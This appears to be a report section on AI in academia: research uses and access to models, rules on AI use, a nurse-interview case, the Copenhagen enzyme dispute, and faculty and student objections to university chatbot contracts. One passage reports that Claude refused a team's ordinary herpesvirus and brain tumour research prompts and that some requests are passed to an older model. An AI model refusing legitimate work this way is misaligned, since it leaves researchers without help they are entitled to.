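A 2026 result suggests how much the choice of model matters. Anthropic had its models design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing binders is an early step towards many drugs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success against 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

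Opus 4.8 was on general sale, so university researchers could have used it, but Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives success rates of 26.7% for Mythos Preview and 22.6% for Opus 4.8 when each worked on all the targets in one session. A biologist without special access would therefore expect about four fewer working binders per 100 designs, which is a small loss. The gap may be wider on other tasks, and Anthropic didn't use its most capable model for this work.

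Paying for a strong model doesn't guarantee that researchers can use it for all their work. Suppliers restrict answers on some biological topics to prevent misuse, and the restrictions also block some ordinary research. Francis, a researcher, told The Scientist that Claude had refused some of his team's prompts on herpesviruses and brain tumours, though the work had nothing to do with biosecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 instead passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says 95% of cases were not passed on, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, but the other 5% are probably concentrated in a few fields. A university with many biologists could ask about these restrictions before it signs a contract.

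Laboratory space may soon limit researchers more than access to models does. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that included a survey of more than 600 scientists, found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A department that buys a better model without adding bench time may only add to its backlog.

### Who pays for access

Most researchers use a free chatbot or pay for their own. *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026) reports on a Springer Nature and Fudan University survey with more than 10,400 responses worldwide, in which only 11% of respondents said their institution funded the AI tool they mainly used. A campus licence would raise that figure quickly, but where the stronger models cost extra, a department with large grants can still buy far more than one without.

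In July 2026 OpenAI promised free ChatGPT accounts to 100,000 academics through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that each recipient would get access to OpenAI's most advanced models and could invite four collaborators. Research Information's *OpenAI launches free ChatGPT programme for 100,000 researchers* said the first 10,000 would come from selected institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in the United States and the École normale supérieure in France, both already privileged. By 10 August more than 13,000 people had applied, for up to 65,000 seats, and OpenAI decided to choose the first 10,000 by lottery (OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026)).

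In November OpenAI doubled the programme to 200,000 researchers but made each new grant smaller. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announces 50,000 grants of ChatGPT Plus, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators. They go to whoever applies first, which favours people who hear about the offer early. Many research projects last longer than the programme, so a laboratory that builds its methods around a free account may have to start paying for it before the project ends.

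The University of Iowa's AI Discovery Initiative is more targeted. It will give up to 120 research projects a year credits for protected access to leading AI platforms, including agents that write code and analyse data, according to the university's *UI outlines strategy for artificial intelligence* (2026). The budget is $1 million over three years, which also has to cover training and a lecture series. Even if it all went on credits, 360 projects would get less than $2,800 each. That won't pay for agents that run all day, but the money will go to researchers who have said what they want it for.

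Academics seem to object less to AI for research than to AI for teaching. The University of California's Academic Council told the president in October that it wasn't against AI or giving researchers access to it, the Daily Bruin reported. The council later complained about how the university had reached its deal with OpenAI. Under that deal, campuses will teach researchers to check work that AI produces.

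### What researchers use chatbots for

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, classified more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's free programme and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research use. Scientists looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT to propose something to investigate, but once they had a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to judge or improve it. All three authors have positions at OpenAI. The scientists had signed up for free AI, so the study describes people already enthusiastic about using it.

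In the Springer Nature and Fudan survey, nearly half of researchers said they often used AI to gather information and edit text. About 48% of early-career researchers often used it for these tasks, compared with 34% of senior researchers. Fewer researchers used it to review papers or decide where to submit. In Russia, 85% of about 1,200 scientists used AI in some way, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026).

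Researchers in Google's survey estimated that chatbots save them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), which relays *Nature*'s coverage of the OpenAI study, reports that 251 of the study's scientists answered questions about their work. They estimated that without AI, writing research code would take almost three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45% said that having to check and correct the answers limited AI's value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates, because people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. Google and OpenAI both sell chatbots, and neither study compared researchers with and without them.

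The time scientists spend checking chatbots' answers deserves more attention than the time they save. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The scientists may well have checked other answers outside the chat, where Liao and colleagues couldn't see it. A scientist who knows the field can check answers quickly, but first-year doctoral students often don't know enough to do so, which is also why undergraduates struggle to spot a chatbot's mistakes.

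Specialists in research integrity worry most about the use of chatbots in peer review. More than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. *How scientists are using AI in 2026* (Margolis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of academics had used AI while reviewing, often against the journal's guidance. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot gives a company someone else's unpublished work without asking the author.

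### Rules from funders, journals, ethics boards and universities

A researcher answers to several bodies at once, and each regulates a different stage of the work.

Funders mainly regulate applications and the people who judge them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, said in September 2024 that applicants may use generative AI if they take responsibility for the result, but that assessors may not use it to judge a proposal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has barred reviewers from using it since 2023. Since September 2025 the NIH has also refused to consider applications that AI has substantially developed, and it has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. The European Commission's living guidelines, first published in March 2024 and since revised, don't bind anyone by themselves.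 They advise researchers to stay responsible for their results, to say which tools they used, and not to upload unpublished work without assurances that nobody will reuse it. Funders change these rules often, so applicants should read the version that applies to their call.

Most journals don't accept a chatbot as an author, because an author has to answer for the work. Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also require authors to say how they used AI. Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before review, have similar rules. arXiv, the main one for physics and mathematics, holds each author fully responsible for a paper's contents however they were produced, including any references a chatbot made up.

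Many researchers don't fully disclose their AI use, partly because they find the rules hard to understand. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 2,600 researchers surveyed by Oxford University Press saw a general lack of clarity about how to disclose AI use. The publisher updated its guidelines for authors and editors at the same time. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), nearly half of authors didn't acknowledge the full extent of their use. Díaz and colleagues end their paper on Madrid's AI policy with a typical one-sentence statement that they used LLM assistants for "limited language editing and stylistic review". They don't name the tool, which hardly matters for language editing. But a paper whose results depend on a model's output should give the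 model, version and prompts, since nobody can repeat the work without them.

Ethics boards, which American universities call institutional review boards, approve studies that involve people. They look at how researchers will handle participants' information and what they will tell participants about it beforehand. American federal rules require researchers to get approval before changing an approved study, and sending the data to a chatbot not listed in the application counts as a change.

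**The university's own rules** determine which data staff may give to which tools. Many universities give little guidance on this. Of the 91 policies that Díaz and colleagues examined, only 13 dealt with data protection or confidentiality and three with checking a chatbot's accuracy. By contrast, the University of California's legal alert *Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) prohibits staff from giving an AI tool any confidential information, whether UC's or a third party's, unless the university has negotiated suitable terms with the supplier. The same rule covers personal information, and the alert warns that sharing it could break privacy laws even with identifying details removed. It also notes that people who used the free version of ChatGPT at the time agreed to defend OpenAI against legal claims arising from their use, while OpenAI capped its own liability at $100 or the amount they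 had paid, whichever was greater.

### Twenty-five interviews with nurses

A doctoral student at a University of California campus has recorded hour-long interviews with 25 nurses about mistakes at work. The transcripts total about 200,000 words, and the student wants to use a chatbot to sort the passages by theme, which would take weeks by hand.

The first thing to check is the consent form. If the nurses agreed that only the research team would see their words, a chatbot supplier is an outsider, whatever the terms of its contract. The student would have to ask the ethics board to approve a change to the study, and the board might want the nurses to consent again. A student who is still planning interviews can avoid this by stating on the form what kind of tool will be used and where the data will go.

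The legal alert rules out using a personal account, even if the student deletes the nurses' names, because a nurse who describes a rare complication on a small ward is easy to identify, and so is the patient. At UC's head office, medical details need special permission even in an official ChatGPT account. The student could remove the passages about patients first, or ask for a locally hosted model approved for such data. If the grant application included a plan for storing the transcripts, the tool must also comply with it. The funders' rules on AI hardly apply here, because they cover applications and reviews.

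The chatbot might also do the analysis badly. To check, the student could sort five transcripts by hand before seeing the chatbot's version, then compare the two. If they disagree on a quarter of the passages, the student has to find out whether the themes were vague or the chatbot misread the nurses' answers. The student also needs to check every quotation in the thesis against the recording, because a chatbot can reword or invent quotations. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the student should run the early transcripts again. Using a model whose weights stay fixed would avoid this problem.

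The methods chapter and any journal article should describe all of this. Examiners still have to decide whether the student can analyse interviews, and no funder or journal will do that for them. If the supervisor asks the student to do the hand sorting first, the student gets practice and the supervisor gets better evidence of that ability than any disclosure statement provides.

### The Copenhagen dispute

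On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only "high-level direction". About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and flagged a known enzyme beside a long row of repeated DNA. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system used in modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

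Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. He told the New York Times that they had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that drafts of his dissertation were on a private Claude account. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team had shared.

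Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberate copying and says he can't show that it took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the phrase "autonomous discovery" understates how much people guided the search.

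Independent discovery is a good explanation, because the agents were searching DNA databases, where different groups can find the same pattern. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". But outsiders can't check either side's account, because the Copenhagen work is unpublished and only Anthropic can inspect its training data and access records. Mestre has since said he will stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

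### What the rules should settle about unpublished work

Universities have stored drafts and emails with Google and Microsoft for years, and both companies do their own research. Chatbots increase the risk to unpublished ideas because researchers explain half-formed ones to them, and the supplier may now have a laboratory working on the same question. A ban on training, which most campus contracts include, covers only part of this risk. The contract should also say whether the supplier's researchers can ever read customers' chats, and give the university a right to see the access records if someone raises a complaint like Mestre's. Researchers with private accounts have to rely on the company's assurances.

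Universities also need to review how they classify data. UC's guide puts unpublished drafts in its second-lowest class. That is about right for most drafts, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on publishing a finding first could lose several years' work if the draft leaked. A university could let researchers put a finding in a higher class until they post a preprint.

It should also be clear who decides whether unpublished work can be shared with a chatbot. An unpublished result usually belongs to a team, and one member can disclose it by asking a chatbot to improve a paragraph. Researchers already ask their co-authors before showing a draft to someone outside the group, and universities could extend this custom to any chatbot they haven't approved.

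Researchers need a way to prove what they knew and when. A university library could accept sealed, dated copies of drafts and analyses at almost no cost. If Mestre had deposited one, an independent expert could have compared it with Anthropic's paper within days. This would have shown whether the Copenhagen team was first, but not whether Claude had learned anything from them.

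## Who decides: managers, academic senates, unions and students

Universities can't write better contracts or clearer rules until they settle who has the authority to do so. In the United States, academics usually share authority over academic matters with managers through an elected senate or council, an arrangement called shared governance. The classic description is a 1966 statement by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and two bodies representing universities and their governing boards. Under the statement, academics are primarily responsible for the curriculum and methods of instruction, while the board and the president mostly manage money and property.

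A chatbot contract is partly an administrative purchase and partly a teaching matter. Universities buy email systems and office software without asking a senate, and the two Californian systems treated ChatGPT in much the same way. DeHoyos notes that CSU's chief procurement officer signed its first contract, and the University of California announced its 2024 agreement on its purchasing website. But students can use a chatbot to do their coursework, so it affects teaching even in courses whose teachers don't want to use it.

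Managers reply that buying a licence isn't a decision about teaching, because nobody has to use the chatbot and teachers still set the rules for their own courses. *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (The College Fix, 2026) reports that academics at UC, like those at Boulder, objected that the deal could signal an "endorsement" of AI use "in all courses".

Each side is right about part of the decision. Price and security are ordinary purchasing questions. The teaching questions are when students get access, what training they need first, and what happens if a teacher has set no rule. The three American systems signed before they had fully answered the teaching questions.

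### California State University

CSU's leaders were discussing a partnership with OpenAI in December 2024, signed the contract on 17 January 2025 without inviting competing bids, and announced it on 4 February. NPR obtained a 2025 document advising officials to defend the lack of competing bids by calling the deal "essential for the success of the CSU's AI strategy". Ed Clark, the chief information officer, told NPR that OpenAI had offered the cheapest way to reach more than half a million people.

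Students had one representative in the CSU AI Initiative. Katie Karroum, a vice president of the Cal State Student Association, helped plan and implement it, according to the association's *CSU Students’ Response to the CSU AI Initiative*. A year later the association reported that students felt excluded from decisions.

People had more chance to object before the renewal. Opponents delivered their petition in January 2026, and in February the faculty union asked for academics to help decide whether to renew. CSU announced on 19 May that it would keep ChatGPT for three more years. Clark defended the decision by citing a unanimous recommendation from an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff. He also cited the system-wide survey, which had no question about people's opinion of the contract.

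The committee's unanimity is surprising, because most of the students and faculty who answered that survey doubted that AI was benefiting education. Perhaps the sceptics on the committee thought an official chatbot was better than thousands of personal accounts, or perhaps the committee had few sceptics. Publishing the committee's reasons would show which, and would make CSU's case much stronger.

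The second contract differed from the first in that CSU compared OpenAI's price with a rival's and gave graduates an extra year of access. In the newsletter announcing the renewal, CSU's chief financial officer promised "clear, consistent and student-centered guidance" on AI, which students had been asking for. A day later, a spokesperson had no details of that guidance, Piedmont Exedra reported.

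### The University of Colorado

Colorado's academics also heard about their contract after the university had signed it, but they got more changes. The university signed the agreement in January 2026 and announced it on 11 February. According to the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026), Jed Brown, the Boulder computer scientist, said the assembly's chair had learned of it only the night before. Provost Ann Stevens acknowledged the university hadn't broadly consulted faculty, staff and students before finalising the contract, and promised to do so from then on (CPR News, *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout*, 2026).

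The assembly asked for a copy of the contract. One of the main worries was that OpenAI could own student data and use it commercially after removing names and other identifiers. On 19 March the university and OpenAI amended the section on student data. The same day, Saliman, Christensen and colleagues (2026) announced in *Message from President Saliman and the Chancellors* that students would have to wait until 14 August for access to ChatGPT Edu. The Faculty Council, which represents academics across the system, had asked for the delay because a mid-semester launch would disrupt courses, according to CU Connections' *ChatGPT Edu access delayed for students*.

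The amendment only partly satisfied the critics. Faith Boninger, who studies contracts between school districts and technology suppliers, told the assembly that it did much the same as the original in more opaque language. Brown objected that it gave the university ownership of work that belongs to students. Even so, the amendment is the clearest case of academics changing an agreement that a university had signed.

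The protests also changed the training, though they didn't create the requirement. The University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available for eligible CU faculty* had announced a brief course from the start. Alastair Norcross, the assembly's chair, said the early version took about five minutes. Over the summer, Boulder's faculty and staff helped build new courses, and CU Boulder now tells users to expect 30 minutes.

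Norcross said that the contract year had begun in January, so the delay left students with about five months of the first year the university paid for, although they would have been away for much of the summer anyway.

Academics at Boulder were less united than the protests suggested. In a survey before the assembly's April meeting, 82% of faculty respondents had a major issue with the contract, but only 49% thought it was against the university's interest. So at least 33% had a major issue with the contract without thinking it was against the university's interest, and many of them may have wanted better terms. Joshua Nunziato, who teaches in the business school, told the meeting that AI could transform teaching and that his colleagues had little data to support their arguments.

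Each campus decides whether to renew and how many licences to fund. Groups of faculty, staff and students are collecting feedback to inform that choice, according to Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026). The assembly planned another survey for November. Norcross said that how far faculty would be involved was a serious question. Brown told Axios that students and faculty had no "agency" in the original decision, and the renewal is the university's first chance to address that complaint.

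### The University of California

UC seemed better prepared to consult than the other two. In December 2025 a workgroup of its Academic Senate, chaired by the English professor James Steintrager, finished a report on AI that called for close collaboration with the administration. Palazoglu (2026), then chair of the Academic Council, the senate's executive body, sent it to the campuses on 5 January. UC Riverside also had a joint council of academics and administrators, whose duties included giving faculty a central voice in buying AI tools (Barish, 2026).

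On 30 October 2026 Susannah Scott, the Academic Council's new chair, wrote to UC's president, James Milliken. The council did not object to AI in general or to researchers having it, but faculty called the wider deal "unwise", Melhado reported. UC announced the deal on 19 November. Scott wrote again the next day that the senate had learned of the final decision an hour before the public did. Council members disagreed about the deal, she wrote, but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process".

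UC says it did consult, according to the Korean news report *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발* (송, 2026). It told the Daily Bruin that it would keep working with the senate and other faculty members as it carried out the agreement.

Both accounts could be accurate. Milliken had the council's objections almost three weeks before the announcement, so UC knew what the senate thought. But the senate got an hour's notice of the final decision, too late to negotiate, and there is no public sign that its letter changed the terms. In a second letter, Scott accepted that the purchase was final and turned to how campuses would introduce the chatbot, which the senate can still negotiate.

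### What the objections changed

| Contract | Announced | Start | Changes after objections | Next renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, first | 4 February 2025 | February 2025 | None apparent | Renewed May 2026 |
| CSU, second | 19 May 2026 | July 2026 | Promise of clearer guidance | By mid-2029 |
| Colorado | 11 February 2026 | Staff 31 March, students 14 August | Data clause amended, student access delayed, training rebuilt | About January 2027 |
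| UC | 19 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | None by early December | By December 2027 |

None of the objections stopped a purchase. Colorado's academics probably achieved more because they had more time. Staff access was due to begin 48 days after the announcement, long enough to read the contract and call meetings, whereas UC left 12 days. The Faculty Council also asked for something managers could grant without cancelling anything, while opponents of the renewal at CSU wanted managers to withdraw a service that people already used.

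Lori Emerson, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Axios that the delay would help only if the university used the time to listen to faculty concerns, and that a delay implied AI's arrival was inevitable. The university used the time to improve the training, but it never reconsidered whether to have a contract.

### Reasons for speed and reasons for delay

Managers have good reasons to hurry. Staff and students were already using personal accounts, so university data stayed under consumer terms for as long as discussions continued. Stevens called Colorado's contract a "pragmatic step to reduce risk now", and at Boulder about 3,000 faculty and staff had signed up for public AI tools with university addresses. Delay also leaves students who can't afford a paid chatbot without one.

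Senates can be slow. Riverside's senate sent its comments on the UC workgroup's report 110 days after Steintrager submitted it, even though it was giving only one campus's views on recommendations and had no contract to negotiate. Suppliers can change their models and prices in that time. A contract that comes up for renewal every year, like Colorado's, lets a university correct a mistake fairly soon.

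Academics have equally good reasons to wait. They plan courses months ahead, so a chatbot that arrives in March comes after they have written the syllabus and set the assignments. Many in Colorado said the agreement gave them too little time, money and support to change their classes. The resolution that the Boulder Faculty Assembly considered in March listed other problems, including uncertainty about who would be legally liable, no training on bias in LLMs and no policy on ethical use. Academics may also notice problems that purchasing staff miss, as happened with the amended data clause. A contract also becomes harder to end once thousands of people rely on the product.

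The argument for introducing a chatbot quickly is strongest for staff, because they handle other people's records, while students have the most reason to want a delay, because it affects their courses most. Colorado's managers had planned to launch for everyone at once, but staff ended up starting in March and students in August, a timetable that suits both groups.

Neither argument justifies keeping the draft contract from academics until it is signed. A few of them, including a lawyer and a computer scientist, could review the draft in confidence in a week or two. Colorado would have lost less time that way than it did by amending its contract in public.

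### Oxford, Radboud and German staff councils

Oxford ran a year-long pilot of ChatGPT Edu before buying it. Managers can learn from a pilot whether people find a product useful, but the participants don't vote on the contract. Oxford's academics do have an unusual formal power, because members of Congregation, the university's supreme governing body of about 5,000 academics and senior staff, can force a debate. At Radboud University, by contrast, the executive board had not replied to the Dutch open letter against AI after a year.

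Public universities in Germany have elected staff councils, and state laws generally give these councils a say before an employer introduces technology that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A chatbot that reports how many messages each named person has sent, as Boulder's does, would probably qualify. The right covers monitoring, not teaching, and the councils usually don't represent professors. Still, a staff council can examine a system before launch, while Boulder's assembly had to demand that chance after the contract was signed.

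### Jobs and teaching autonomy

Some academics also fear that universities will use chatbots to replace them. There are few examples of California State University attempting this, according to Local News Matters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026). But the California Faculty Association, a union of 29,000 professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches, wanted a law passed before there were more cases.

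California's Senate Bill 928 passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 27 August 2026. The text, given in CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026), requires the instructor of record for a California State University (CSU) course, the person officially responsible for it, to be a human being who meets the university's requirements for teaching staff. The same applies to librarians, counsellors and coaches. The law explicitly lets CSU employees keep using AI to help with their work. California's community colleges already had similar protection from two earlier laws, according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*.

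Nobody had registered opposition to the bill, perhaps because it would change so little. It would stop CSU from listing a chatbot as the teacher of a course, but CSU could still put one lecturer in charge of 600 students and have AI tutors answer their questions and mark their work. Patrick Oberle, a geographer at Sacramento State, told CalMatters he worried that campuses would encourage AI marking and then enlarge classes, though he said this hadn't happened in any formal way.

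Union bargaining can go further than the law because it covers workload and working conditions. In 2025 the union filed a complaint about Sacramento State, where Alexander Sidorkin, then the chief AI officer, had offered academics a tutoring chatbot in return for their course materials. About 18 sent materials on the first day, before university leaders told him to withdraw the offer. The union also objected to a proposal, which Sidorkin still defends, to tell students that AI was better than nothing when no counsellor was available.

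In a March 2026 settlement, Sacramento State agreed to negotiate with the union before introducing bots whose "primary purpose" is to do union members' work or evaluate faculty. The wording leaves a large gap, because ChatGPT is a general chatbot whose primary purpose isn't teaching, no matter how much tutoring it does.

Sidorkin, a union member, called the complaint a mistake that made the union look like Luddites. He said dozens of Sacramento State academics had built chatbots for their own courses. Trials of lecturer-designed tutors support that kind of work. The settlement doesn't seem to threaten it, since it covers what the university introduces rather than what a lecturer builds.

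The union has filed a separate charge against CSU over the AI purchases, and the state's labour board was due to meet about it in July 2026. If the board agrees with the union, CSU may have to bargain before it buys its next chatbot, which would give academics more power than any advisory committee does. AI was also a sticking point in contract talks that June. The union wants protection for members who use AI and for those who refuse, money for training and stronger rights over the teaching materials they write. The office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes says the union's members do not "inherently oppose" AI.

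The AAUP's 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, calls for shared governance of AI and a way to opt out of using it. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) cites the report to support the principle that the faculty who use AI tools should make the decisions about them. The association also wants the senate to have authority over AI. The principle works better for a tool that one teacher chooses for one course than for a campus licence, which also affects students, other staff and teachers who avoid the tool. A senate vote would include those teachers, but students and professional staff would need to be represented elsewhere.

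### What students ask for

Students at CSU have asked most clearly for consistent rules. Karroum told the education news site EdSource that some professors teach students to use AI while others forbid it, and that both could "coexist right now without a policy". She wants students to help write the rules. In a white paper published in February 2026, the student association welcomed the system-wide ChatGPT licence for preventing a gap between rich and poor campuses, but argued that "access alone is not equity". It described the introduction of ChatGPT as rushed, and reported that many students didn't know they had access and that unreliable detectors had led to false accusations.

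McLean (2026) reports in *How to navigate AI adoption* that students and faculty at Columbia University objected in May 2026 to an AI voice reading out graduates' names, and that in October students joined walkouts calling for a freeze on AI.

Students and academics want a larger say for partly conflicting reasons. Academics mostly want each teacher to decide, which is why students face different rules in every course. Giving senates more power could therefore leave students just as confused about the rules.

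San Diego State University surveyed its students in 2023 after they complained about inconsistent rules on AI. One wrote, "Please just tell us what to do and be clear about it." The campus senate approved guidelines, and in 2025 it required every teacher to state a position on AI in the syllabus. Teachers can still ban or encourage its use. James Frazee, the campus's head of information technology, said this compromise would never have happened without the survey.

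Across CSU, only 68% of teaching faculty include such a statement. If the same share of courses have one, a student taking five courses would have, on average, one or two with no written rule. The other campus senates could copy San Diego State's requirement without waiting for the chancellor's guidance.
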